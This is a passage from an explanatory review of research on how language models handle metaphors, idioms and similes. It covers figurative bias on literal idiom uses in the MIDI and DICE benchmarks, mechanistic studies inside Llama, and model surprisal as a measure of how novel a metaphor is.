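- Bob is allergic to nuts (unrelated).

The test also covered irony, indirect requests and other kinds of indirect language, with 20 to 40 questions of each kind. Hu and colleagues compared the answers of 374 people with the probabilities that seven models gave to each answer's number. Across the kinds of question, people mostly chose the right answer, occasionally the literal one and rarely any other. The version of DaVinci that Prystawski and colleagues had used came closest to this pattern, but it favoured the literal answer more than people did.

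Two of the smaller models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, generally preferred the literal answer, while the two weakest showed no preference beyond chance. A literal error can be a sign of more understanding than a random one, because taking words literally requires some grasp of their ordinary meaning.

### What counts as a literal answer?

On metaphors, the pattern of errors was less clear. DaVinci and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, gave the answer about enjoying nuts a higher probability than the one about hired squirrels. Hu and colleagues label the answer about nuts "plausible literal", but describe it as a figurative reading when they discuss the results. Both descriptions are defensible, because the answer treats the squirrels as a comparison but the nuts as real nuts. Whether these models' errors on metaphors count as literal therefore depends partly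 on how a researcher classifies this answer.

Two further experiments give some idea of how the models reached their answers. Hu and colleagues removed the stories and asked 30 people and the three best models what the remarks meant. For both people and models, accuracy fell only a little on metaphors but a good deal on irony. To interpret the metaphors, they evidently relied more on what they knew about investors and squirrels than on the story. The researchers then shuffled either the sentences or all the words in the stories and remarks. The models still did reasonably well on most kinds of question but not on metaphors. This is some evidence that they had not merely associated "investors" with "stocks", because that association would survive the shuffling.

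Hu and colleagues didn't compare conventional with novel metaphors, and their example, which describes investors as squirrels collecting nuts, would be hard to classify. Few readers will have heard investors described that way, but English already uses "to squirrel away" to mean saving something up.

The Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH) covers metaphors of varying novelty. Tong (2026), in *Dissecting Incongruity*, describes it as containing over 10,000 paraphrases of sentences with metaphorical words, drawn from academic writing, news, fiction and conversation, and 1,500 items with an inapt paraphrase. Following the guidelines, annotators identified a word's more basic meaning before selecting the inapt paraphrase. The wrong answers should therefore tend to follow the word's literal sense.

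A model that chooses an inapt paraphrase hasn't necessarily read the metaphor literally. In an invented example, the sentence "he devoured the novel" has the apt paraphrase "he read the novel eagerly" and the inapt paraphrase "he ate the novel". A model could choose the second because it interpreted the sentence as being about eating a book, or because "devour" and "eat" are similar words and it made little use of the rest of the sentence. Tong included the inapt paraphrases to detect this reliance on similar words. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so telling them apart would require another test, such as asking the model what happened to the book.

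Some of the options also lie between literal and figurative. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) prints a prompt with a MUNCH sentence in which Sartre makes a suggestion "in apocalyptic tones". The prompt offers "in apocalyptic language" and "in apocalyptic speeches" as possible paraphrases, and the model can choose either, both or neither. "Language" seems the better fit. "Speeches" is closer to the idea of voice, but a model that chose it would hardly have taken "tones" to mean musical notes.

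Tong found MUNCH challenging for GPT-3.5 and for LLaMA, an early Meta model. Low accuracy alone doesn't show whether models take novel metaphors literally. To judge that, we would need to know how often a model chooses the inapt paraphrase at each level of novelty, and how often people do so on the same sentences.

### Meanings for invented sayings

Models can also make the opposite mistake and find a figurative meaning where there is none. In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, would explain sayings that users had made up. One summary explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick the same person twice.

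Part of that answer is reasonable. Someone who heard the sentence in conversation would assume the speaker meant something by it and would probably interpret it similarly. GPT-4 and the students in the Serbian poetry experiment did much the same when they made sense of reversed metaphors such as "a butterfly is a man". The mistake is presenting an invented phrase as an established saying. A better answer would offer the interpretation and add that the phrase doesn't seem to be in use.

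The badger example and others like it show that the mistake happens, but not how often. People share the funniest answers and seldom post searches that returned a sensible summary or none at all. Adding the word "meaning" after a phrase also presupposes that the phrase has one, so the same model might respond differently to a neutral question.

A controlled study could mix invented sayings with real idioms and novel metaphors, let models answer that a phrase has no established meaning, and ask people the same questions. Researchers could also include the anomalous sentences that psychologists write as controls. If a model explained "every drop of rain was attacked" as confidently as the novel metaphor "every second of our time was attacked", that would suggest it supplies figurative meanings indiscriminately.

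Tests that offer only literal wrong answers can't detect a model that finds a figurative meaning in everything. Such a model would get full marks on MiQA's questions about what a metaphor implies, and its score could be mistaken for good judgement. These tests therefore also need sentences for which the literal meaning is right. As with made-up phrases, models can be biased towards figurative readings of real idioms that a writer uses literally.

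### Similes in generated pictures

Literal readings are easier to see in pictures. A picture of a man eating "bread as hard as stone" should not contain a stone. In *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) gave 1,576 similes to five image-generation models. Each simile compared something to one of 80 kinds of object that a standard image-recognition program can identify. The program found that object in 30 percent of the pictures from Dreamlike, the model with the lowest rate, and in 61 percent of those from Qwen-Image, the model with the highest. Three people rated a sample of 500 pictures. They agreed closely with the program about whether the object was present, and they tended to rate pictures that clearly showed it as worse matches for the sentence's meaning.

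This is good evidence that image generators often draw what a writer mentioned only for comparison, but much weaker evidence about how language models interpret text. An image generator has one component that processes the words and another that produces the picture, and the second could draw a stone even if the first had represented the bread as hard. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and a caption that mentions a stone usually accompanies a picture of one. Qwen-Image had the highest rate even though it uses a language model to process prompts, so a stronger language component is evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

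A visible source object isn't always a misreading, either. A human illustrator might put a stone on the plate because hardness is difficult to show in a picture. Without pictures that people drew from the same sentences, we can't compare the models' rate with a human one. Wang and colleagues also built their set around types of object and sentence pattern, not novelty, so it can't show whether unfamiliar similes lead to pictures of the source object more often than familiar ones do.

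### Are literal readings more common when a metaphor is new?

A model that is less accurate on novel metaphors will probably give more literal readings of them, because it makes more errors of every kind. Suppose a model misreads 5 of 100 conventional metaphors, 2 of them literally, and 15 of 100 novel ones, 6 of them literally. The number of literal readings has tripled, but they make up 40 percent of the errors in both cases. Novelty has made errors more common, but no more likely to be literal. If 12 of the 15 errors on novel metaphors were literal, that would suggest that novelty also makes the model favor literal readings.

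A test therefore has to count literal readings separately from other errors and include metaphors that vary in novelty or familiarity, but few tests do both.

| Test | Can it detect literal readings? | Does it include both familiar and unfamiliar metaphors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fig-QA | No, the wrong answer is the opposite meaning | No matched conventional set |
| Prystawski and colleagues | No, none of the four paraphrases is literal | Yes, with familiarity ratings |
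| Comșa and colleagues | Yes, but random errors look the same | No, conventional only |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, apart from one ambiguous answer | Not separated |
| MUNCH | Partly, because similar words can also attract a model | Yes, different levels of novelty |
| Mazzoli and colleagues | Yes, separately from the opposite meaning | Yes, with familiarity ratings |

The most direct evidence comes from the Italian study by Mazzoli and colleagues, in which six small models gave literal answers more often when metaphors were less familiar. But familiarity accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in whether a model gave a literal answer. The models may also have chosen some of those answers only because the text was probable on its own, regardless of the metaphor.

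Their results also allow a rough estimate of which errors unfamiliar metaphors added. In the smallest Minerva model, familiarity correlated much more strongly with accuracy than with literal answers, so a substantial share of the extra errors must have been opposite meanings. In the largest, the two correlations were about equally strong, so most of the extra errors may have been literal answers. However, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, and it is unknown whether human readers would also choose the literal answer more often for less familiar metaphors.

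## Why do models miss the literal sense of familiar idioms?

Many idioms can also be meant literally. "Kick the bucket" can mean to die or to strike a bucket with a foot, and only the context shows which meaning the writer intended. In a 2026 test, two leading models understood nearly every figurative use of idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but fewer than half of the literal uses. The likely cause is figurative bias, a tendency to choose the figurative meaning even when the context is neutral or literal. This bias may simply reflect how often each meaning occurred in the training data, but that is less certain.

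### Idioms in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026) introduced MIDI, a set of 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. The researchers grouped the languages by how much digital text and institutional support each has. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource; Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic are medium-resource; and the other twelve, including Persian, Tamil and Yoruba, are low-resource.

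Every idiom appears in one sentence and one short dialogue that use it figuratively. About five in six also have a sentence and a dialogue that use the same words literally. There are 8,378 contexts in total. Native speakers wrote the sentences. GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and the answer options, and native speakers revised them. In three of the languages, the drafts were so poor that the speakers rewrote almost everything.

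After each context, the model has to say what the phrase means by choosing one of four options. In one Vietnamese item, a man is found to be "catching fish with two hands", and both of his girlfriends leave him. The options are:

- cunning behaviour by someone who wants many things at once (the figurative meaning, and right here)
- catching two fish at the same time (literal)
- a talent for catching fish with both hands (literal)
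- a hard-working person who does many jobs at once (figurative, but wrong)

In a literal context, the right answer is a literal one. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the nine models, none of which saw solved examples. Guessing would get 25 percent right. Gemma-3 is a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, and Mixtral is from the French company Mistral.

| Model | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Medium-resource, figurative | Medium-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal |
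|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

The first three models did worse on literal uses than on figurative ones in every group of languages, and worst in the high-resource languages, which have the most text. Mixtral did better on literal uses in two of the three groups, but it interpreted far fewer figurative uses correctly. Dialogues helped a little more than single sentences, with GPT-5.2 rising from 65.1 to 67.1 percent in the high-resource languages and from 68.5 to 77.1 percent in the low-resource ones.

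### Native speakers on the same questions

A low score on literal uses could mean that the questions are bad. To check this, Almheiri and colleagues tested native speakers of nine of the languages on the questions for a random tenth of the idioms. The speakers averaged 94 percent. On the same questions, the best commercial model for each language averaged 81 percent and the best open model 72 percent.

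The next table compares people with Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions, in percent. It leaves out Vietnamese, which has no literal items in MIDI.

| Language | People, figurative | People, literal | Gemini, figurative | Gemini, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 95 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| Russian | 100 | 98 | 100 | 30 |
| Arabic (UAE) | 95 | 100 | 95 | 72 |
| Indonesian | 90 | 92 | 95 | 75 |
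| Arabic (Egypt) | 100 | 82 | 100 | 65 |
| Arabic (Morocco) | 95 | 83 | 95 | 28 |
| Minangkabau | 100 | 88 | 79 | 88 |
| Yoruba | 100 | 86 | 95 | 71 |

People averaged 97 percent on figurative uses and 89 percent on literal ones, a drop of 8 points. Gemini dropped 36 points, from 95 to 59 percent. Its excess drop, calculated the same way as for novel metaphors, was therefore 28 points. The samples are small (the literal score for Yoruba seems to come from about seven questions), but the Russian gap of 68 points, on about 40 questions, is far too large to be due to chance.

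Some of the literal questions are nevertheless flawed. The speakers settled on the answer options while revising the dialogues, after the sentences had been written, so the literal option doesn't always fit the literal sentence. Almheiri and colleagues say this happened especially in Japanese, where an idiom may have several plausible literal readings. The human scores support this, since Japanese speakers got 100 percent of the dialogue questions right but only 78 percent of the sentence questions. In Russian, however, people scored 98 percent on the sentence questions and Gemini scored 69 percent, so poorly matched options can't be the main explanation there.

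Chinese accounts for 300 of the 628 high-resource idioms, but no Chinese speakers took part in the comparison. The 35.2 and 40.2 percent in the first table therefore depend partly on questions that may be harder or more flawed than the Russian ones. Almheiri and colleagues also warn that the languages differ in how many idioms they contribute and how many of these have a literal use. The dataset is better for finding broad patterns than for ranking languages.

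### Measuring figurative bias

Almheiri and colleagues measured the bias by asking models what each phrase meant without any context. The only options were the phrase's figurative and literal meanings, both correct, so the choice shows which one the model prefers by default. The bias is the percentage of figurative choices minus the percentage of literal ones. Gemini chose the figurative meaning 89.7 percent of the time and the literal one 10.3 percent, a bias of +79.4. GPT-5.2 had a bias of +54.9, Gemma-3 of +57.4, and Mixtral of −2.1, which is almost neutral.

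Almheiri and colleagues report that models with a stronger figurative bias were better at figurative uses and worse at literal ones. Mixtral, which was nearly neutral, had the highest literal accuracy, 64 percent over all languages. Among the three models with the strongest bias, literal accuracy fell as the bias rose, from 53.2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 52.1 for Gemma-3 and 50.8 for Gemini.

Across all nine models, the bias correlates only weakly with literal accuracy (0.19), compared with 0.77 for figurative accuracy. If anything, models with a stronger bias had slightly better literal scores, probably because some of the models with little bias were poor at everything. The gap between a model's two accuracies is a fairer measure because it partly cancels out general ability, and the bias has a correlation of 0.87 with that gap.

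Even this figure needs caution, because the weaker models' low scores may not reflect what they can do. In the paper's main results, Qwen-3 4B, a small Alibaba model, scored 30.6 percent on sentences in the high-resource languages, but in a later experiment it scored 61.9 percent before any intervention. Llama-3.1 8B's score on sentences in the medium-resource languages rose from 27.6 to 78.6 percent between the same two experiments. Differences this large suggest that the researchers changed how they ran the test or read the answers.

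A model with a strong default can still use context. Gemini chose the literal meaning 10.3 percent of the time without context and 50.8 percent of the time in a literal context, where it still missed the literal meaning in about half the cases. The comparison is rough because the second test had four options, but the context evidently changed many of Gemini's answers.

The wording of the question may also encourage figurative answers. "What does the phrase 'kick the bucket' mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition, and few people would ask it about a real bucket. The wording can't fully explain the models' errors, because native speakers answered the same question and mostly chose the literal meaning when it was right. But models may be more sensitive to the wording than people are.

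### Knowing what the idiom means

Two further tests show that the strongest models don't fail for lack of knowledge. In the first, Almheiri and colleagues gave the models each idiom without context and asked them to choose its figurative meaning from the same four options. Across all languages, Gemini got 95.0 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 89.3 percent. Both got about 98 percent in the high-resource languages, even though they did worst on literal uses there.

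The second test supplied a figurative context and the idiom's meaning in English. Gemini scored 98.0 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 96.4 percent. Weaker models gained much more from the definition, and Mixtral rose from 55.4 percent in the first test to 80.8 percent in the second.

Almheiri and colleagues call the second test "reasoning", but a model could pass it by matching the English definition to the option that translates it. The results fit that possibility, because when the definition was included, it hardly mattered whether the context was a sentence or a dialogue. Both tests also cover only figurative meanings. As the researchers acknowledge, neither shows how a model sets aside a remembered meaning when the context requires the literal one.

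### English idioms with their wording unchanged

For English, the closest comparison is DICE, a test from *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024). In older collections, literal uses often differ from figurative ones in wording. "The bucket was kicked by him" and "he kicked the tin bucket" both sound literal, so a model can use the altered wording as a clue without considering the rest of the sentence. DICE uses the same wording of the idiom for both senses. One sentence is advice to carpenters not to sand "against the grain", and another describes a woman who gives in out of duty although it "went against the grain".

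The test has 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences, half of which use the idiom literally. The figurative sentences come from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and four people with university training in linguistics removed any that still allowed a figurative reading.

GPT-4 was told to use each idiom literally, but the annotators judged 465 of its 2,349 sentences to be figurative, such as "It was a close call when the hiker almost slipped off the cliff." This is a kind of figurative bias, though some idioms can hardly be used literally, and the annotators set aside another 462 sentences for that reason.

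Mi and colleagues then asked thirteen other models and model versions, some of them small, whether each idiom was figurative or literal in its sentence. They counted the idioms for which a model classified every figurative sentence correctly, every literal sentence correctly, or both. The table gives the percentages for six models when they were given no solved examples.

| Model | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | All sentences right |
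|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.5 | 80.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.8 | 72.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.2 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 91.1 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

The lower three models strongly prefer figurative answers, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o show no preference. Mi and colleagues also give an accuracy for each kind of sentence, but these figures appear to be F1 scores. For instance, Flan-T5 Small classified every literal sentence correctly, yet its literal "accuracy" is 66.7 percent, which is the F1 score of a model that always answers "literal." The counts in the table are a better guide because F1 scores understate the imbalance.

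Mi and colleagues conclude from the last column that even the best models don't use context effectively. That is a harsh reading, because each idiom has about five sentences on average. A model that classified 88 percent of sentences correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all five right for only about 53 percent of idioms. Llama 3.1 405B classified 88 percent of sentences correctly and got every sentence right for 60 percent of idioms. Most of that drop comes from requiring every sentence for an idiom to be correct.

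The balanced results of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's 35 percent on literal uses in MIDI. Mi and colleagues asked whether the use was figurative or literal, which made the literal use an explicit option. Their annotators also kept only clearly literal sentences, and many of these contain a cue, such as a locomotive that blows off steam. The languages and models differ too, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters most. Asking one model both questions about the same sentences would be a simple check.

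### Two meanings inside one model

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that favour each meaning. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information held at each word.

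They took 245 idioms that people had rated as plausible in a literal sense and put each into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it has favoured the figurative meaning, while "angry" or "mad" suggests a real bucket. The researchers chose the telltale words for each idiom automatically:

1. A larger Llama model wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so").
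2. The same model scored every possible next word after each paraphrase.
3. The 20 words whose scores were higher by the widest margin after the figurative paraphrase became the figurative set, and the 20 at the other extreme became the literal set.
4. The combined probability that the small model gives to each set, after the original idiom, is its figurative or literal score.

The researchers then disabled one part of the model at a time by replacing its activity at the idiom's words with its average over all the idiom sentences. Disabling the early layers lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. For attention, the largest difference was in the second layer, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. Disabling parts beyond the first few layers had almost no effect. Except in the first layer, disabling the early parts affected the two paraphrases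 less than the idioms, so these early parts seem to matter especially for idioms.

As a further check, Oh and colleagues copied the activity of the early feed-forward parts and 20 selected attention heads (subunits of the attention parts) from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying randomly chosen parts did almost nothing. The effect varied a lot (standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58), so these averages may describe many individual idioms poorly.

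*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) supports the early timing with evidence from a different model, Gemma 2-2B. It found that information passes between the words of an idiom in the first three layers and that the model combines their meanings in the next three. It also found attention heads that were active for several different idioms.

The literal meaning persists beyond these early layers. Oh and colleagues traced two routes from the idiom to the predicted word. One passes through the word after the idiom ("because" in the example) and carries mainly the figurative meaning. When they replaced the activity at "because" with activity from the literal paraphrase, the literal score rose by up to 0.13 and the figurative score fell by up to 0.10. The other route goes directly from the idiom to the prediction and carries mainly the literal meaning. When they replaced the idiom's activity with that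 of the figurative paraphrase and left "because" unchanged, the literal score fell by up to 0.25.

When a literal context sentence came before the idiom, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, but less strongly. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then favoured the literal meaning. Disabling it there raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one.

This order of events suggests how figurative bias could arise. The model retrieves the figurative meaning early, and if the later correction is too weak, the model keeps that meaning even in a literal context. Oh and colleagues did not test this directly, because they studied only sentences in which context had moved the model toward the correct meaning. They found similar patterns in three other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, but models such as GPT-5.2 may work differently. They also note that disabling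 parts of a model can make it behave in ways it otherwise never would.

### Is the default just the commoner meaning?

Almheiri and colleagues suggest that models prefer figurative meanings because idioms are mostly figurative in the training data. Bayes' rule shows what such a default should do:

odds of a literal use, given the context = odds of a literal use in general × (probability of the context with a literal use ÷ probability of the context with a figurative use)

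Suppose writers use an idiom figuratively 19 times out of 20. A reader should then choose the literal meaning only if the context is more than 19 times as likely with a literal use as with a figurative one. For "kick the bucket", a mention of spilt milk and a barn floor would easily meet that threshold. A vaguer context might not, and the reader would then be right to stay with the figurative meaning.

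Frequency could therefore explain why models default to the figurative sense, but it doesn't by itself explain why they fail when the context is clear. Native speakers also encounter most idioms in their figurative sense, yet they got 89 percent of the literal uses right. For frequency to explain the models' failures, models must also either give context less weight than people do or treat the question as a request for a definition.

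The most direct evidence on frequency comes from Mi and colleagues, who counted how often each idiom occurs in a web corpus of 52 billion words. Frequency had no consistent relation to overall accuracy in 9 of the 13 models. But with more frequent idioms, the models generally did better on literal uses and worse on figurative ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with a phrase made models more likely to read it figuratively.

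This result doesn't refute the frequency account, because the counts combine literal and figurative uses. A phrase may be frequent because people often use it literally, in which case the account would predict better accuracy on its literal sense. Mi and colleagues similarly suggest that models have seen both uses of the frequent phrases, but they say this explanation needs further study. A proper test needs the ratio of figurative to literal uses for each idiom. MAGPIE, a collection with 56,622 examples of 1,756 English idioms, could supply a rough ratio, although many of its literal examples change the idiom's wording.

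Some of the apparent bias toward figurative readings has little to do with idioms. When Mi and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, one figurative and one literal, Flan-T5 XL switched from answering mostly "figurative" to answering "literal" almost every time. The percentage of idioms for which it got every literal sentence right rose from 13.0 to 99.8, and the percentage for which it got every figurative sentence right fell from 91.1 to 0.1. Two examples can't have changed what the model learned about idioms in training. The literal example came last, so the model may have repeated the most recent answer.

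Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both literal and figurative uses seem to have a much smaller bias. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa classifier mistook literal uses for figurative ones only slightly more often than the reverse. Some of those apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. For example, the paper counts a sentence beginning "At first blush, the committee's reputation" as a confident error, but "at first blush" looks figurative there.

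The differences between languages are also hard to explain with a simple frequency account. Gemini gave the correct figurative meaning for about 98 percent of idioms in both the high- and medium-resource languages, but its accuracy on literal uses was 40 percent in the high-resource languages and 72 percent in the medium-resource ones. The high-resource idioms may be more strongly figurative in ordinary writing, or their literal questions may be harder. Almheiri and colleagues collected ratings of each idiom's familiarity and literal plausibility, which could help decide between these explanations, though they warn that the ratings may be noisy.

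Frequency is a plausible reason why models default to the figurative meaning of familiar idioms, but nobody has yet compared models' answers with how often each meaning occurs in their training data.

### What this would mean for novel metaphors

None of these experiments included novel metaphors, so extending the account to them is an inference. The words in a novel metaphor will mostly have appeared in the training data with their literal meanings. If models default to the more common meaning, they should interpret familiar idioms figuratively too often and novel metaphors literally too often.

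The effect should be largest when a novel metaphor could also be literally true. "Our new manager is a locksmith" might mean that she finds a way past every obstacle, or that she used to repair locks. The literal meaning of "viruses are travellers" is so absurd that almost any context favours the figurative one, so a literal default would do little harm. Most novel metaphors in the existing tests are also absurd when read literally.

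The limited evidence is mixed. The small Italian models gave slightly more literal answers for less familiar metaphors, but Google's AI Overviews gave figurative meanings even for invented sayings, so the form of a phrase or the wording of a question may be enough to prompt a figurative answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers could test both models and people on familiar idioms and on sentences like the one about the locksmith, placing each in figurative, literal and neutral contexts.

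## Does a model's surprise at a word track how novel a metaphor is?

A model's surprise at a word tracks how novel a metaphor is, but only moderately. Language models tend to give words in novel metaphors lower probabilities than words in conventional ones. In ordinary text, however, a word's rarity predicts people's novelty ratings better than the models' probabilities do. A low probability also doesn't show that a model has failed to interpret the metaphor.

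### From probability to surprisal

The surprisal of a word w depends on the probability a model gives it after the preceding words:

surprisal(w) = −ln P(w | preceding words)

With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, and each tenfold fall in probability adds 2.3. If a model splits a word into pieces, the word's surprisal is the sum of the pieces' surprisals.

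As an example, Momen and colleagues use two sentences that Lai and colleagues wrote for their brain-recording experiment. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "sank" a surprisal of 4.36 in the conventional "upon hearing the news my spirits sank", which is a probability of about 1 in 80. In the novel "upon having the data my prediction sank", the surprisal is 10.28, or a probability of about 1 in 29,000.

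Psychologists use surprisal to study reading, because people tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. People also spend longer on novel metaphors, so surprisal might reflect novelty. Measuring surprisal doesn't require a model to follow instructions or answer questions.

### Sixteen models and four sets of metaphors

Momen and colleagues measured the surprisal of metaphorical words with 16 variants of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They used four sets of metaphors. Two contain the same 15,155 words from the VU Amsterdam corpus, labelled by the crowd scores in one set and by the dictionary method in the other. The third contains Lai and colleagues' 208 conventional and novel metaphors, and the fourth contains the 200 sentences written by GPT-4o.

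To see how well surprisal separates novel from conventional metaphors, the researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If we pick one novel and one conventional metaphor at random, the AUC is the probability that the novel one has the higher surprisal. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The rank-biserial correlation expresses the same result on a scale from −1 to 1. It subtracts the probability that the conventional metaphor has the higher surprisal from the probability that the novel one does:

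rank-biserial correlation = AUC − (1 − AUC) = 2 × AUC − 1

The smallest GPT-2 had an AUC of .819 on the crowd labels, equivalent to a correlation of .638. The table shows this correlation for the smallest and largest models in each family, before any training to follow instructions.

| Model | Corpus, crowd labels | Corpus, dictionary labels | Lai sentences | GPT-4o sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
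| GPT-2 base | .638 | .581 | .276 | .511 |
| GPT-2 XL | .566 | .539 | .414 | .587 |
| Llama 1B | .532 | .480 | .450 | .508 |
| Llama 8B | .488 | .431 | .483 | .557 |
| Qwen 0.5B | .598 | .543 | .374 | .382 |
| Qwen 14B | .470 | .430 | .504 | .536 |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant, but none is strong enough to make surprisal a good detector of novel metaphors. Only 353 of the corpus words count as novel under the crowd labels, so even a small error rate on the other 14,802 produces many false alarms. If surprisal were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, then at an AUC of .819, a cutoff that caught half of the novel words would also catch about 10 percent of the conventional ones, or roughly 1,460 conventional words for 176 novel ones. The real distributions aren't normal, so this is only a rough guide.

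Surprisal nevertheless does about as well as an earlier method designed to predict metaphor novelty. In 2018, Parde and Nielsen predicted novelty scores from a wide range of linguistic features and reached a correlation of .44. Surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 has a correlation of .419 with the continuous crowd scores. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different novelty ratings.

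The correlation also varies with the type of text. On the crowd labels, the rank-biserial correlation for the smallest GPT-2 was .693 in fiction, .653 in news, .588 in academic writing and .482 in conversation. On the dictionary labels, conversation had the highest correlation, .800, but only 11 of its 1,774 metaphorical words were novel.

### Adding the rest of the sentence

Ordinary surprisal depends only on the words before the one being measured. This is a problem for metaphors in natural text, because the words that make a use figurative may come later. In "the arrested water", a model scores "arrested" before it reaches "water". The first word of a sentence is an extreme case. "Struggled" in "Struggled with it a little" has a surprisal of 17.13, mainly because almost any word could begin a sentence.

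Momen and colleagues therefore devised a variant called cloze surprisal, after the cloze test:

1. Ask the model to predict the missing word in a sentence, and show the sentence with a blank ("The ----- water shone and danced").
2. Append the complete sentence as the answer ("The arrested water shone and danced").
3. Measure the surprisal of "arrested" in the second copy, where the model already has the rest of the sentence from the first copy.

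With this method, the surprisal of "Struggled" falls to 14.92. The smallest GPT-2's correlation with the crowd labels rises from .638 to .687, the highest in the study. Llama 8B's correlation rises from .557 to .684 on the GPT-4o sentences, and Qwen 14B's rises from .504 to .539 on the Lai sentences.

Other models got worse, including all four GPT-2 models, whose correlations fell by 0.08 to 0.16 on the Lai sentences and by 0.17 to 0.28 on the GPT-4o sentences. One GPT-4o pair shows how this can happen. Ordinary surprisal for "anchor" is correctly lower in the conventional "her family was her emotional anchor" (4.32) than in the novel use, where the smell of coffee becomes "an anchor to mornings that no longer came" (7.52). With cloze surprisal, the smallest GPT-2 reverses the order, giving 14.12 to the conventional use and 12.42 to the novel one.

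It is unclear how much the later words contribute to these changes. Momen and colleagues expected cloze surprisal to help most with metaphors early in a sentence, but found no relation to position. In the Lai sentences, the metaphorical word always comes last, so any change must come from the prompt, the repetition or the information that the sentence ends there.

Training models to follow instructions also had mixed effects on how well surprisal tracked novelty. Momen and colleagues compared six instruction-trained models with their base versions on all four sets, using ordinary surprisal and no added instruction. The correlation fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons. The three Llama models improved by 1 to 4 points on the two corpus sets, but the two larger Qwen models lost about 14 points on the GPT-4o sentences.

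### Larger models do worse on one kind of data and better on another

On the corpus data, the correlation fell as model size increased in all three families, except that two GPT-2 sizes tied on the dictionary labels. On the Lai sentences, it rose with size in every family. It also rose with size on the GPT-4o sentences, except between the two largest GPT-2 models, where it fell from .629 to .587.

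The trend on the Lai sentences is less certain than the one in the corpus. With 104 sentences of each kind, each correlation has a standard error of about .07. Testing every model on the same sentences makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. Even so, the rise from .450 to .483 between the smallest and largest Llama could easily be chance. The rises of .138 in the GPT-2 family and .130 in the Qwen family are more convincing, as is the agreement among the three families.

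A second study helps explain the opposite trends. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) compared surprisal with word frequency on the 15,155 corpus words. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, so training data can't explain the differences between them. The researchers also used 154 copies of the smallest model, saved at different stages of training.

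They measured word frequency in two ways. One was a general estimate for English that combines several large sources, and the other was a count of how often each word occurred in Pythia's training text. They took the negative logarithm of each measure, so a higher value means a rarer word. The table gives rank correlations with the crowd's novelty scores.

| Predictor | Correlation with novelty | AUC |
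|---|---|---|
| Rarity in general English | .66 | .90 |
| Rarity in Pythia's training text | .63 | .90 |
| Surprisal, smallest Pythia | .45 | .83 |
| Surprisal, largest Pythia | .31 | .75 |

Both measures of rarity predicted the scores better than surprisal did at any model size or stage of training, even though a frequency count ignores the sentence. It gives "arrested" the same value in "the arrested water" as in a police report. The result is therefore evidence about the crowd scores as well as the models. Crowdworkers may judge rare words to be novel, as Reimann and Scheffler's comparison with dictionary labels suggested, or writers may use rarer words when they coin metaphors, or both.

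### How frequency enters surprisal

Surprisal includes frequency by definition. It splits exactly into a part that depends only on how common the word is and a part that depends on its context:

surprisal(w) = −ln P(w) − ln [P(w | preceding words) ÷ P(w)]

Suppose "sank" makes up one word in 100,000 of ordinary English, which gives it a rarity of 11.5. The words "my spirits" make "sank" much more likely and subtract about 7.2, leaving the surprisal of 4.36 from the earlier example. The words "my prediction" subtract only about 1.2. Since the word is the same in both metaphors, the difference in surprisal comes entirely from the context.

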